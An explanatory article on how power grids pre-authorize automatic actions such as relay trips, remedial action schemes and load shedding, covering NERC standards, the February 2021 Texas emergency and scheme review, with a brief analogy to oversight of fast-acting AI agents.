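# Pre-authorized action envelopes for AI systems that act faster than humans can review

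## Why some power-grid actions cannot wait for a person

A pre-authorized action envelope is a set of actions that a machine may take without asking anyone, subject to triggers, size limits and conditions that people set beforehand. Electric power grids depend on such envelopes. When lightning hits a transmission line, or a large power station shuts down without warning, equipment must finish responding before anyone in a control room could read the alarm. Engineers therefore decide in advance what the equipment may do. Developers of AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks through software tools) now face a related decision about what to permit when nobody can review each action first.

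### Frequency and voltage

Grids can store only a little of the electricity they carry, so power stations have to produce it as customers use it. North America has four large grids, or interconnections, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops their reliability standards. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) treats each interconnection as a single large machine whose generators turn in step. The speed of that machine is the grid frequency, nominally 60 hertz (cycles per second). It rises when power stations put in more energy than customers take out, and falls when they put in less. Small deviations happen all the time, but large ones cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. Protective devices therefore disconnect the generators, which deepens any existing shortage.

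When a large generator fails, the heavy rotors of the other generators slow slightly and release some of their stored energy. This inertia gives a few seconds for governors, which work like a car's cruise control, to let more steam or water into the turbines. Under a common setting, a frequency drop of 5 percent, or 3 hertz, would call for a generator's whole output range, so a dip of 0.1 hertz draws roughly 3 percent of its capacity, if it has that much to spare. The setting determines how much each generator should add, so nobody has to decide during the failure. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a generator lost in Kentucky. Frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators across the whole eastern grid begin to respond in a fraction of a second, before operators can act.

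In a NERC example from the western grid, frequency reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after the loss. Governors only stop the fall; slower controls, partly automatic and partly manual, return frequency to 60 hertz over the following minutes. If the governors cannot stop the fall, under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) disconnects preset blocks of customers as frequency drops below set levels. Generators fail somewhere on the grid every day, so the early steps are routine, but load shedding is reserved for severe cases.

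Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure at a point on the grid. Unlike frequency, it is local. It depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power does not travel far, so nearby equipment has to supply or absorb it. Too little makes voltage sag and, past a certain point, collapse uncontrollably. Too much can raise voltage beyond what the insulation withstands, causing dangerous arcs. Both problems can develop quickly. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, three blocks of generation totalling about 2,000 megawatts disconnected in 20 seconds as voltage rose, according to the timeline from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators.

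### Faults, relays and cascades

A fault is a short circuit. Lightning, a tree or an animal gives the current an unintended path, and current surges while voltage drops. A protective relay measures both and, if they meet a set condition, signals a circuit breaker, a heavy switch, to open. Many relays reconnect the line after a preset delay, on the assumption that the cause was temporary, then disconnect it again and leave it off if the fault is still there. Engineers arrange relays so that the smallest possible section loses power. Backup relays wait a little longer and act if the first ones fail, but they disconnect a larger section.

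Relays can trip a line in less than 0.1 second, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). At the fast end, T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes a 2019 fault on a 345-kilovolt line in New Mexico that was cleared in 24.36 milliseconds. One relay scheme operated in 1.56 milliseconds, and the breaker's mechanical operation took up most of the total time. The article showcases one manufacturer's equipment, and ordinary installations may be slower.

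Power-grid faults must be cleared quickly to keep generators in step with the grid, as well as to limit equipment damage. While a fault near a power station holds voltage down, the generators cannot send their power out, but steam or water keeps driving them, so they speed up. If the fault lasts longer than the critical clearing time, they get too far ahead of the rest of the grid to fall back into step. Under one approach in guidance from ENTSO-E, engineers compare this limit with the time the protection actually takes, including signalling between the ends of the line and opening the breaker, with no time allowed for a person to act.

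Opening a breaker removes the line but leaves the demand for the power it carried. The current automatically redistributes at once over every remaining path, so each disconnection puts more load on neighbouring lines. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and may touch a tree, which causes a new fault. Its relay may also trip it when there is no fault. The most common line relay calculates the apparent impedance, Z = V/I, where V is voltage and I is current, and trips the line if Z stays inside a preset zone for a set time. A fault lowers V and raises I, so Z drops sharply. Heavy load at low voltage also lowers Z. If current doubles while voltage falls by 10 percent, Z drops to 45 percent of its earlier value.

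The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that such relays cannot distinguish the conditions created by several outages occurring together from a real fault, so they disconnect more and more undamaged lines. This is a cascade, a sequence in which each disconnection causes the next. The Task Force judged that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started", and in August 2003 one spread from Ohio across much of the northeastern United States and Canada within seven minutes. Because a relay's response to the first fault can cause the next disconnection, relay action is a poor model of a purely protective act.

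Operators defend against cascades mainly by maintaining a safety margin. Under the N-1 criterion, they must run the grid so that it would survive the loss of its most important generator or line. According to FERC, after such a loss, called a contingency, operators generally have at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the next one. The margin gives them this time, provided that automatic equipment gets the grid through the first seconds.

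### From milliseconds to hours

Some overloads are less urgent. Heat in a line grows with the square of the current, so 50% more current produces 2.25 times the heat, but the metal takes minutes to warm through. Lines therefore have a normal rating and a higher emergency rating, which may apply for two or four hours. The table compares the different speeds, using figures from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, NERC and FERC.

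| Problem | Time available or typical course | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a line | Relay trips in under 0.1 second | Relay and circuit breaker |
| Generators swinging against each other after a fault | A stable grid settles within 3 seconds, or within 30 in slower cases | Automatic controls, sometimes a wider protection scheme |
| Sudden shortage of generation | Frequency reaches its low point in about 10 seconds | Inertia and governors, then load shedding |
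| Remaining gap between supply and demand | 1 to 10 minutes | Central automatic control and dispatchers |
| Line above its normal rating | Minutes to hours, depending on the overload | Operators |
| Grid unable to survive another loss | 30 minutes at most | Operators |

An operator has to notice an alarm, work out what caused it, choose a remedy and send a command or telephone a power station. That takes minutes, and by then the events in the first three rows are over. If a transmission line fails and its neighbour runs hot, an operator usually has time to shift generation elsewhere, but there is no time if the failure leaves a power station about to lose step with the grid. How long an operator has depends on which limit the grid is approaching, so engineers cannot tell from the triggering event alone whether a person could have handled it.

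### Relays, wider schemes and operators

Relays that isolate faulty equipment form the innermost layer of the response. They work mostly from measurements at the ends of the line they protect and, if all goes well, disconnect only the equipment that has failed.

A second layer protects the wider system, often by disconnecting things that are working properly. A remedial action scheme (RAS) detects a predetermined condition, such as the loss of a particular line, and carries out a predetermined correction, which may be to cut a generator's output, disconnect customers or reroute power. The *Draft Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* (2022) from AEMO, Australia's energy market operator, describes the purpose as preventing outcomes such as cascading outages after a contingency. UFLS also belongs to this layer, but a fall in frequency triggers it, whatever the cause. In both, somebody loses supply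 or income so that the rest of the grid keeps running. Approving a load-shedding scheme therefore means deciding beforehand whose power will be cut, a choice that rarely arises when a relay clears a short circuit.

Operators, the outer layer, see more of the grid than any single relay measures and can weigh circumstances that no designer listed, but they need minutes to do it. The inner layers can act before those minutes have passed. A relay that is set too sensitively will trip a heavily loaded line that an operator could still have relieved. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) requires relays to detect all faults reliably, but their settings must not limit how much power a line can carry or interfere with operators' ability to protect the system. This limit on automatic authority exists partly to leave room for human judgement.

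### What an action envelope contains

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a power station has five 300-megawatt generators and sends its 1,500 megawatts out over two parallel lines. Simulations show that one line alone can carry 1,000 megawatts before the station loses step with the grid. If a line fails while the station runs at full output, the other would have to carry all 1,500 megawatts, and the station could lose step within seconds. A RAS that disconnects two generators reduces the flow to 900 megawatts.

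| Part of the envelope | In the example |
|---|---|
| Trigger: the measured condition that starts the action | The breakers on either line open |
| Permitted action | Disconnect generators at this station |
| Size limit | Two generators, 600 megawatts in all |
| Arming condition: the state of the grid in which the scheme may act | Station output is above 1,000 megawatts |
| Approver | The people who accept the design before it enters service |
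| Later check | Engineers compare each operation with the design |

The size limit matters because disconnecting generators also disturbs the grid. Removing 600 megawatts lowers frequency across the whole interconnection, and governors elsewhere have to make up the difference. Disconnecting a third generator would relieve the line further but worsen the shortage. The arming condition keeps the scheme idle when it could only do harm, since below 1,000 megawatts the surviving line can carry all the power. *Contingency Remedial Actions*, a help page for the PowerWorld grid simulator, also treats arming and triggering separately, and says that whether an action is currently armed depends on the present state of the system.

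A person makes this decision months or years in advance, for a whole class of cases, namely every failure of one line while output is above 1,000 megawatts. This leaves time for long study and many simulations, whereas an operator facing the event would have only a second or two. However, the class may include a case that the approver would have refused. On an evening when the grid is already short of generation, losing another 600 megawatts might be the worse of two bad outcomes, but the scheme will still disconnect the generators unless someone wrote that condition into the arming rule.

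AI agents raise the same problem for two separate reasons, speed and volume. An agent works through tool calls, each of which requests one action, such as running a command or sending a request to a service. Some calls may be too urgent for review, as when an agent defending a computer network has to block an intruder before a person has finished reading the alert. Even if every call could safely wait, a group of agents can make more of them in an hour than a reviewer could read in a day. Pausing before each call solves the speed problem wherever a delay is acceptable, but it does not reduce the number of calls to review. Extra reviewers can handle more calls, but they cannot meet a deadline of half a second. Grid engineers deal mainly with speed, since a protection scheme may sit idle for months and then have a fraction of a second to act. An agent's ordinary tool calls often have no such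 deadline, so any claim that there is no time to ask a person needs evidence.

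## Which actions are made automatic and which stay with operators

To show that nobody has time to intervene on the grid, engineers first compare how long a person needs to respond with how long it takes before damage, instability or a cascade becomes unavoidable. If the person needs longer, only a machine can respond in time. To justify automation, engineers also need a trigger that a device can measure, a response that they have worked out from earlier studies, and planning rules that permit it. No single standard lists these tests in this order; planning rules, scheme definitions and operating procedures each contain some of them.

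### How long an operator has

A sudden loss of generation makes the simplest calculation. Let H be the energy stored in the grid's spinning rotors divided by generating capacity. The result is in seconds: H = 4 means that the rotors hold enough energy to supply full output for four seconds. If generation falls short by a share ΔP of capacity, frequency starts to drop at the rate

df/dt = ΔP × f0 / (2H)

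where f0 is the normal frequency. The 2 appears because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a rotor that slows by 1 percent gives up about 2 percent of its energy.

On a 60 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds, a 10 percent power deficit drains 2.5 percent of the stored energy each second, which slows the rotors by 1.25 percent, or 0.75 Hz, per second. Frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins in Texas, in about 0.9 seconds. It falls to 57.5 Hz in about 3.3 seconds, before an operator could finish reading the alarm.

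The formula describes only the first moments. It leaves out the governors, the drop in power drawn by motors as they slow down, and the generators that disconnect because of the low frequency. It also treats the whole grid as one machine, although frequency briefly differs from place to place.

A small loss in Texas gives a rough idea of the formula's error. NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, the report of a joint inquiry with FERC, describes a generator that failed at 1:18 a.m. on 15 February while producing 133 megawatts. Stored energy during the emergency ranged from 254 to 349 gigawatt-seconds, so the formula predicts an initial fall of 0.011 to 0.016 Hz per second. The measured average was about 0.003 Hz per second, although governors had little capacity left to add. An error of this size hardly affects whether a person could step in, because even at a quarter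 of the rate in the worked example, frequency would reach 59.3 Hz in under four seconds.

Operators can lengthen the deadline beforehand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, monitors stored energy directly. When stored energy drops to 120 gigawatt-seconds, operators start bringing more spinning generators online.

Operators need minutes to assess a problem. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1158* (2024) allows them up to 15 minutes to troubleshoot with an engineer if the software that checks the grid's condition stops producing results, and requires an assessment by other means within 30 minutes of the last good result. Operators can often take that long to deal with an overloaded line. ERCOT's *Constraint Management Plans and Remedial Action Schemes* (2026) therefore directs planners to look first at the load a line can carry for 15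 minutes, and to use it to build plans for operators to follow after a failure.

Under the same rules, an automatic sequence does not count as a RAS if an operator alone starts it. In this intermediate case, a person makes the decision and the machine carries it out, which helps when the decision takes a minute but switching by hand would take twenty.

### Triggers and responses fixed in advance

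The condition that triggers a RAS must be one its equipment can measure, such as an open breaker or a frequency below 59.3 Hz. A relay cannot respond to an approaching shortage of gas at several power stations, because nothing at a substation measures it. Even a suitable measurement has some tolerance. On 15 February, relays set to 59.3 Hz disconnected about 276 megawatts of customers, although the lowest frequency recorded that night was 59.304 Hz.

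Engineers must also know the right response beforehand. Henneberg and Erwin, engineers at two western US utilities, list the basic studies in their paper *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. Simulations should show that the action solves the problem in every case the scheme is meant to cover and does not clash with other schemes. The simulations should also show what happens if one component acts by mistake or fails to act.

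Most schemes exist to meet TPL-001, the main North American standard for transmission planning, which sets the range of conditions planners must study. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020) contains the current version, TPL-001-5.1. Planners simulate peak and off-peak demand, then vary assumptions such as the load forecast, power transfers or generator retirements. Each simulation must remove everything that protection systems would disconnect without operator action. Planners may reuse a study for up to five years, or longer with a technical justification, if the grid has not changed materially.

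This search has gaps. A planner need not fix a problem that appears in only one of the varied cases. If simulations show that an extreme event would cause a cascade, such as a wildfire, a cyberattack or the loss of a gas pipeline that feeds several power stations, the planner has to evaluate possible remedies, but the standard does not require the grid to survive. A separate planning standard has covered extreme temperatures since April 2026, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026).

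A scheme triggered by the failure of one particular line won't respond when thirty generators freeze one after another. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) fills part of this gap, but its response is cruder because the relays disconnect the same customers whether a storm or a broken turbine caused the shortage.

### What planning rules permit

An action can be fast, measurable and well studied and still be off limits. TPL-001-5.1, which became enforceable in July 2023 according to Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024), restricts when a plan may rely on disconnecting customers. The standard allows a town with only one line to lose power when that line fails. It is much stricter about cutting off firm customers (those with a claim to uninterrupted supply) whom the failed equipment was not directly serving, which FERC calls non-consequential load loss.

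| Event in the planning study | May the plan disconnect other firm customers? |
|---|---|
| Loss of one generator, line or transformer | No, except up to 75 megawatts after a special review |
| Loss of a generator, time to adjust, then a second loss | No, with the same exception |
| Fault combined with a stuck breaker or failed protection component | Generally no above 300 kilovolts; yes at lower voltages |
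| Loss of a line or transformer, time to adjust, then another | Yes |
| Loss of two circuits on the same towers | Yes |

To use the 75-megawatt exception, which applies in the United States, the planner must hold open meetings and state how many customers would lose power, how often and for how long, how the outages would affect health and safety, and which alternatives it rejected. If the plan would rely on the exception in the first year of the study, and the exception involves at least 25 megawatts or equipment above 300 kilovolts, the regulators responsible for retail service must have no objection. NERC then checks for harm to reliability elsewhere.

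Generators get less protection. The standard allows the loss of generation after any contingency, and a generator disconnected by a RAS does not count as having lost step with the grid. A scheme that drops 600 megawatts of generation when one line fails can therefore comply, subject to separate limits on interrupting firm transmission service. Dropping 600 megawatts of firm customer load instead would be eight times the cap.

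The standard also includes the time test. Planners may count on switching lines or moving generation after a failure only if operators or automated systems can do this within the time the equipment ratings allow. If operators would be too slow, planners have to automate the response, build more equipment or keep flows lower before any failure.

These limits restrict planners much more than operators in an emergency. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 1141* (2024) authorizes operators to order load shedding or remove generation before flows pass a stability limit. Operators act more slowly than automatic systems, but they have wider authority and can see what is happening that day.

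A successor, TPL-001-6, won 87.5 percent approval in an industry ballot, and Texas RE expected it to go before NERC's board in October 2026.

### Texas, 15 February 2021

Texas came close to a total blackout during a winter storm because generators kept failing faster than ERCOT, the grid operator, could replace their output. ERCOT's grid is not synchronized with neighbouring grids, so it had to restore frequency with its own resources. Shortly after midnight, its reserves fell below the required 2,300 megawatts. At 1:20 a.m., operators ordered utilities to begin disconnecting customers.

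| Time (a.m.) | Frequency | Total load shedding ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:00 | Rising; above 60 Hz by 2:02 | 10,500 MW |

Two automatic limits lay below them. At 59.3 Hz, relays would disconnect a first block of customers, about 5 percent of load. At 59.4 Hz, a nine-minute timer started on protective relays at many generators. If frequency had stayed below that level until the timer ran out, about 17,000 megawatts of generation would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the whole ERCOT grid. Frequency crossed 59.4 Hz at 1:51 and stayed below it for 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

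Operators could manage this because the failures came one after another. Between 1:44 and 1:49, five generators totaling 1,712 megawatts failed or ran down, and frequency fell by 0.31 Hz, roughly one seven-hundredth as fast as in the worked example. If all five had failed at the same instant and nothing else had responded, frequency would have reached 59.3 Hz in about three seconds, according to the formula, leaving the load shedding to relays. NERC similarly says that operators usually shed load by hand when frequency or voltage declines slowly, and relays do it when the decline is rapid.

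The operators had the advantage of acting early. Their first order went out while frequency was still close to normal, because reserves had dropped below 1,430 megawatts, the threshold for the highest emergency level. A UFLS relay would have waited until frequency was more than 0.6 Hz lower. But a computer could have monitored the same reserve threshold. The operators contributed a judgement about how much load to disconnect, and the blocks they began with were too small to keep up with the failures.

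Manual action also used up some of the automatic protection. Certain large customers in Texas count as reserves because their equipment disconnects automatically if frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. At 1:11 operators called on some of them early, which left fewer to disconnect if frequency dropped further. Over the next five minutes, the reserve available from such customers fell from 907 to 391 megawatts.

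The outcome does not prove that human control works at this speed, because frequency recovered with less than five minutes left on the timer and relays had cut off some customers automatically. The automatic alternative was not clearly safer either. NERC warned that a block of automatic shedding might have pushed frequency well above 60 Hz or raised local voltages enough to disconnect more generators, and said only a detailed simulation could determine how far the blackout would have spread.

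### Why other decisions stay with people

After the first two hours, the problem was how to share out a shortage that lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 megawatts. Utilities normally rotate such outages so that no neighbourhood stays dark for long. A relay that measures frequency cannot detect who has already been without heat. A Texas rule, *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch* (2001), required ERCOT's emergency load shedding to be non-discriminatory. In 2021 rotation largely failed because too few circuits were available. Utilities had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, and also keep at least 25 percent of load connected for automatic underfrequency load shedding (UFLS). Some utilities therefore cut circuits they would otherwise have reserved for UFLS.

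Operators did not prevent every bad choice either. Most of the gas production and processing facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect. Manual load shedding cut power to some of them, which contributed to the decline in gas supplies for power stations. The person giving the order did not choose the circuits, so the mistake had been made months earlier, as it could have been with an automatic scheme.

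Other decisions need agreement between organisations. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, had a 3,000-megawatt limit on transfers from its northern to its southern region. At 5:50 p.m. on 16 February, its operators asked the operators of neighbouring grids to allow 3,700 megawatts. They studied the request and refused 20 minutes later because the extra flow would have overloaded their own lines or forced further cuts in imports. At 6:40 p.m. MISO disconnected 700 megawatts of customer demand. An automatic scheme could have done this immediately, but it could not have tried to negotiate a higher limit first.

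Most network switching stays manual because operators usually have minutes to respond to an overload, and because the effect of opening a line depends on which other lines are out of service that day. The division between automatic and manual switching is also partly a matter of custom. ERCOT's rules mention controllers that switch voltage equipment "that would otherwise be manually switched", and Spanish operators were still switching some of theirs by hand in April 2025. Texas also permits automatic mitigation plans, which may reconfigure the network but may not move generation or disconnect customers.

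The case for automation is weakest for restoring power. Once the grid is stable, operators don't need to reconnect customers within seconds, and reconnecting too many could recreate the shortage. By 2:30 a.m. ERCOT had ordered utilities to restore 1,500 of the 10,500 megawatts, and it had to shed more load later that day. On the evening of 16 February, MISO ordered 300 megawatts restored at 7:50. It ordered the rest at 8:41, once more generation was running and demand was falling. In Texas, ice damage delayed restoration for some customers, and large industrial sites needed manual work before they could be reconnected.

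### When a scheme takes the place of a line

Planners partly create the deadline that the time test treats as a fact about the grid. *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), a consultants' presentation to FERC staff, gives an example. A customer using 1,000 megawatts is supplied over two lines that can carry 500 megawatts each. If one fails, the other is loaded to twice its limit. With a third line, the remaining two could carry the full demand after a failure, and no one would need to act urgently. Planners could instead use a RAS to cut the customer's demand by 500 megawatts the moment a line fails.

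The saving explains much of the popularity of remedial action schemes (RAS). California's grid operator credits them with allowing 21,000 megawatts of new renewable generation to connect, and says they are usually much quicker and cheaper than new infrastructure. Around 2016 there were 552 schemes in North America, by Henneberg and Erwin's count, and just over half were in the West. By contrast, PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic region, recommended $275 million of upgrades in 2015 so that it would no longer need a scheme dating from 1987.

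ERCOT fought over the same choice for three years. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2022) on a proposed change to its operating guide, ERCOT argued that the only effective way to limit the risks of remedial action schemes (RAS) was to restrict them to genuine reliability needs. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2023) acknowledged that some market participants wanted to keep or expand RAS to relieve congestion, the extra cost when full lines block cheaper power. South Texas Electric Cooperative replied in its *NOGRR Comments* (2023) that reducing risk also costs money, whether for new lines or for more analysis and oversight. The state regulator approved the change in October 2023, according to ERCOT's *Limit Use of Remedial Action Schemes*.

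Under ERCOT's current rules, a new scheme must prevent a violation of security criteria that market tools cannot resolve. Its owner must also submit an exit strategy naming the transmission project or other measure that will deal with the problem. Once ERCOT's systems can support it, the 2023 change will add an exception for schemes that let certain generators deliver a required minimum of power. Rules differ in other regions. Levitt and colleagues read PJM's rules as barring a scheme in a corrective plan from disconnecting customers, and the Southwest Power Pool's as letting one disconnect up to 200 megawatts of load and 600 megawatts of generation.

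Planning studies can make the cheaper option, a RAS instead of another line, look safer than it is. In the proceeding that led to FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), NERC and a group of grid operators said that planners applying TPL-001 must assume that every RAS works correctly. Other rules test for failures separately, but a study that makes this assumption leaves out the risk that the scheme fails. Levitt and colleagues say that well-managed schemes can increase reliability and warn of added complexity, but they give no failure rates, so their presentation doesn't show whether two lines and a RAS are as dependable as three lines.

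A remedial action scheme (RAS) is easiest to justify during a maintenance period. Suppose a customer has three transmission lines and one is out for several weeks. Without a RAS or a fourth line, operators would have to cut the customer's demand by 500 megawatts for the whole period, in case a second line failed. A RAS would make the cut only in the unlikely event of that failure, and would stay disarmed for the rest of the year. The customer would have to agree to this, because 500 megawatts is far above the cap for firm load. Using a RAS as a permanent substitute for a line is harder to defend, because demand and generation will keep changing after engineers choose its trigger and response.

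## How an automatic scheme is reviewed, armed, tested and retired

A remedial action scheme (RAS) that is safe when approved may not stay safe as the grid changes. In North America, NERC's reliability standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, took effect on 1 January 2021 and governs a scheme from its first approval to its retirement. Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026), a Texas RE presentation from August, lists standards due to take effect as late as October 2029, and none replaces PRC-012-2.

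Earlier rules varied by region. In 2007 FERC declined to approve three standards because they relied on regional reviews and NERC had not submitted the regional procedures. Henneberg and Erwin, who helped draft PRC-012-2, report that every region ran its own review process and several used their own definition of a scheme. FERC approved a single continent-wide process in September 2017, in Order No. 837.

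| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a file on the scheme | Owner | Before service, functional change or retirement |
| Review it | Reliability coordinator | Four months, or an agreed schedule |
| Resolve every problem found | Owner | Before service, functional change or retirement |
| Re-evaluate the scheme | Planning coordinator | Every five years |
| Analyse an operation, or a failure to operate | Owner | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
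| Write a corrective plan for any deficiency | Owner | Six months |
| Test the scheme's functions | Owner | Every six years, or twelve for limited impact schemes |
| Update the register of schemes | Reliability coordinator | Every twelve months |

### What counts as a RAS

The formal definition of a RAS covers automatic corrective action in response to predetermined grid conditions. The actions it lists, such as disconnecting generators or customers, are only examples. The purpose may be to meet a reliability standard, to keep stability, voltage or power flows acceptable, or to limit a cascade or extreme event.

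Fourteen exclusions follow the definition and keep everyday protection and control equipment, such as relays that only clear faults, from counting as a RAS. UFLS also falls outside the definition and has its own standard. A device that isn't on the list of exclusions is a RAS only if it meets the whole definition. The classification matters to owners because a RAS needs outside approval before it enters service.

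### The owner's file and the outside review

In the simplified power station example, a RAS is to disconnect two of the five 300-megawatt generators if either line opens while output is above 1,000 megawatts, the most one line can carry. The owner must first send a file to the reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees grid operations across a wide area. The United States had 15 reliability coordinators when FERC approved the standard.

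The file contains maps and diagrams, the failures that should trigger the scheme, its actions, logic and settings, and a description of how the owner will test it. It also summarizes the design studies, including their dates and the grid conditions they covered. The owner must also show that the scheme will not interfere with other protection. Interference can be indirect. For example, a scheme that reconfigures the network changes how much current will flow into a later fault, so relays set for the old amount may not operate correctly.

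The coordinator works through a checklist that includes whether the scheme acts quickly enough, whether its arming conditions suit its purpose and whether its design allows periodic testing. It need not repeat the owner's simulations, since NERC accepts a summary detailed enough to convince the reviewer. FERC estimated the coordinator's paperwork at 16 hours of an engineer's time and 4 of a clerk's, compared with 24 and 12 for the owner. If the coordinator finds a problem, the owner may propose a different remedy, but the coordinator makes the final decision.

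Bonneville, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, objected that four months was too long for a review. Western reviews were taking two weeks, and Bonneville asked for a limit of four weeks. FERC kept the longer period to keep the rule consistent, noting that owners and coordinators could agree on another schedule.

NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer partly because it sees more of the grid than any owner, including neighbouring areas where another company's scheme might interact with the new one. The coordinator is also less likely to have a stake in the result. An owner may want a RAS for economic reasons and overlook the risks it creates elsewhere, and the planners involved may have business ties to the owner. The regional bodies that handled earlier reviews had a different potential conflict of interest because they also audited compliance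 with the standards.

Reviewers are not completely separate from scheme owners. In the West, WECC's Remedial Action Scheme Review Subcommittee assists the coordinators, and its members include people from the utilities Southern California Edison and Portland General Electric. Such a panel supplies expertise that a coordinator may lack, but only the coordinator can approve a scheme. Coordinators also focus more on operations than on long-term planning, so they depend on the owner to tell them about future changes to the grid.

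### Two tests for single failures

Unless a scheme has limited impact status, it must pass one test for acting by mistake and another for failing to act. These tests correspond to what protection engineers call security (the likelihood that a scheme remains inactive when it should) and dependability (the likelihood that it acts when it should).

In the inadvertent-operation test, one component malfunctions and causes the scheme to act when it should not. All of these conditions must then hold:

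- The main grid remains stable.
- No cascade occurs.
- No equipment exceeds its applicable rating.
- Voltages stay within the limits for the period after a contingency, including limits on how far they may change.
- Brief voltage swings stay within acceptable limits.

At the example station, a faulty contact might signal that a line has opened when both lines are carrying power. The RAS would then disconnect 600 megawatts unnecessarily. The design passes if the grid can lose that much and still meet all five conditions. Otherwise, the owner can require two of three independent signals to agree before the scheme acts, so that one faulty contact cannot trigger it.

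In the failure-to-operate test, one component fails when the scheme is supposed to act. The grid must still meet the TPL-001 planning requirements for the event the scheme was built to handle. Suppose a line fails while the station is running at full output, and one of the two generator breakers sticks. The design fails the test because only 300 megawatts disconnect, leaving 1,200 megawatts on a line that can carry 1,000, and the station may lose step with the grid.

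The owner could fix this by ordering three generators to disconnect, because two would still respond if one breaker stuck. However, if all three respond, the grid loses 900 megawatts instead of 600. A false operation would also disconnect 900 megawatts, which makes the inadvertent-operation test harder to pass. The extra generator doesn't help if a single controller sends all three orders and fails, so the owner would need a second controller or another automatic backup. NERC accepts operators as the backup if they can act within the time that equipment ratings allow, but here the station could lose step within seconds.

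The inadvertent-operation test protects the grid more than individual customers. None of its five conditions limits how many customers may lose power by mistake, so a RAS can pass even if it would cut people off when nothing is wrong, as long as the rest of the grid meets those conditions. NERC considered such a limit unnecessary because planners may use a RAS to disconnect customers only where TPL-001 permits it for the event in question.

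TPL-001 sets no performance requirements for extreme events, so a scheme built only for such an event does not need backup components to pass the failure-to-operate test. It must still pass the inadvertent-operation test, so that it does not endanger the grid by operating under ordinary conditions.

### Limited impact schemes

A remedial action scheme (RAS) has limited impact if neither its failure nor its inadvertent operation can cause or contribute to cascading, uncontrolled separation, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations on the main grid. The owner proposes this status and the coordinator decides whether to grant it. A limited-impact scheme is exempt from both single-component tests and needs a functional test every twelve years instead of every six. It still needs initial approval, an evaluation every five years and an analysis after each operation.

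NERC argues that backup components would complicate these schemes with little benefit to the grid. In one of its examples, a RAS disconnects generation to relieve an overloaded line. If the scheme fails, the line may exceed its rating, but the scheme can still qualify if studies show that the effects will stay within a defined area. This condition is stricter than the ordinary tests in one respect, because it covers failure or false operation from any cause, including several faulty components at once, but it tolerates local damage.

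FERC said that limited-impact schemes must still comply with TPL-001, including its 75-megawatt limit on disconnecting firm customers after certain events. Bonneville and ITC, a transmission company, wanted NERC's glossary to define "limited impact". Bonneville complained that the existing wording did not explain how these schemes differed from others, and proposed distinguishing them by whether they could affect neighbouring companies' equipment. FERC declined, saying that schemes vary and that only one standard used the term. Coordinators therefore have to judge case by case how far a local problem could spread.

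Many older schemes received limited-impact status automatically when the standard took effect, because western or northeastern regional bodies had already classed them as local. The western class covered schemes whose failure would not violate regional performance criteria, cut off 300 megawatts or more of customer load, or cause the loss of 1,000 megawatts or more of generation. The example RAS would not have qualified, since its failure could cause the loss of the full 1,500 megawatts. The western definition quoted in PRC-012-2 mentions only failure to operate, whereas the limited-impact definition also covers inadvertent operation. Planning coordinators had until 1 January 2026 to complete the first evaluation of existing schemes, so some may have held the status for up to five years before anyone checked them against the full definition.

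### Changes that need new approval

An owner must return to the coordinator for review before making a functional change to a scheme. A change is functional if it alters the conditions the scheme monitors, its actions or its level of redundancy, changes its logic other than to correct an error, or replaces hardware with something that does more than the original. A digital relay can replace an old mechanical one without review if it performs only the same functions, but not if the owner also uses it to add new logic.

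Changes to numerical settings usually do not count as functional changes. In one of NERC's examples, a scheme arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts, and a later study shows that it should arm at 450. The owner may lower the level without new approval if nothing else changes. In another example, a scheme monitors two lines that connect a group of generators to customers. Someone then taps one of the lines to supply more customers, which leaves three lines whose loss matters. The scheme needs two more inputs and new logic to monitor the third line, so this is a functional change even if the scheme still disconnects the same amount of generation.

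The distinction spares coordinators from reviewing every adjustment, but a wrong setting can make a scheme fail just as wrong logic can. If the example station's owner raised the arming level from 1,000 to 1,200 megawatts, the RAS would stay unarmed at an output of 1,100 megawatts, even though one line could not carry that much. PRC-012-2 would not require the coordinator to approve the new setting. The next planning evaluation should reveal the mistake, but it might be almost five years away. A functional test could miss it because the equipment would be operating according to its settings.

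### Arming by operators or by computer

A scheme can be in service without being armed. Operators arm some schemes by hand when grid conditions call for it, and if they forget, the grid is left unprotected. In other schemes, a computer compares measurements with set criteria and arms or disarms the equipment. Operators then don't have to remember, but the scheme depends on the measurements and software being right. NERC therefore includes automatic arming in the failure-to-operate test.

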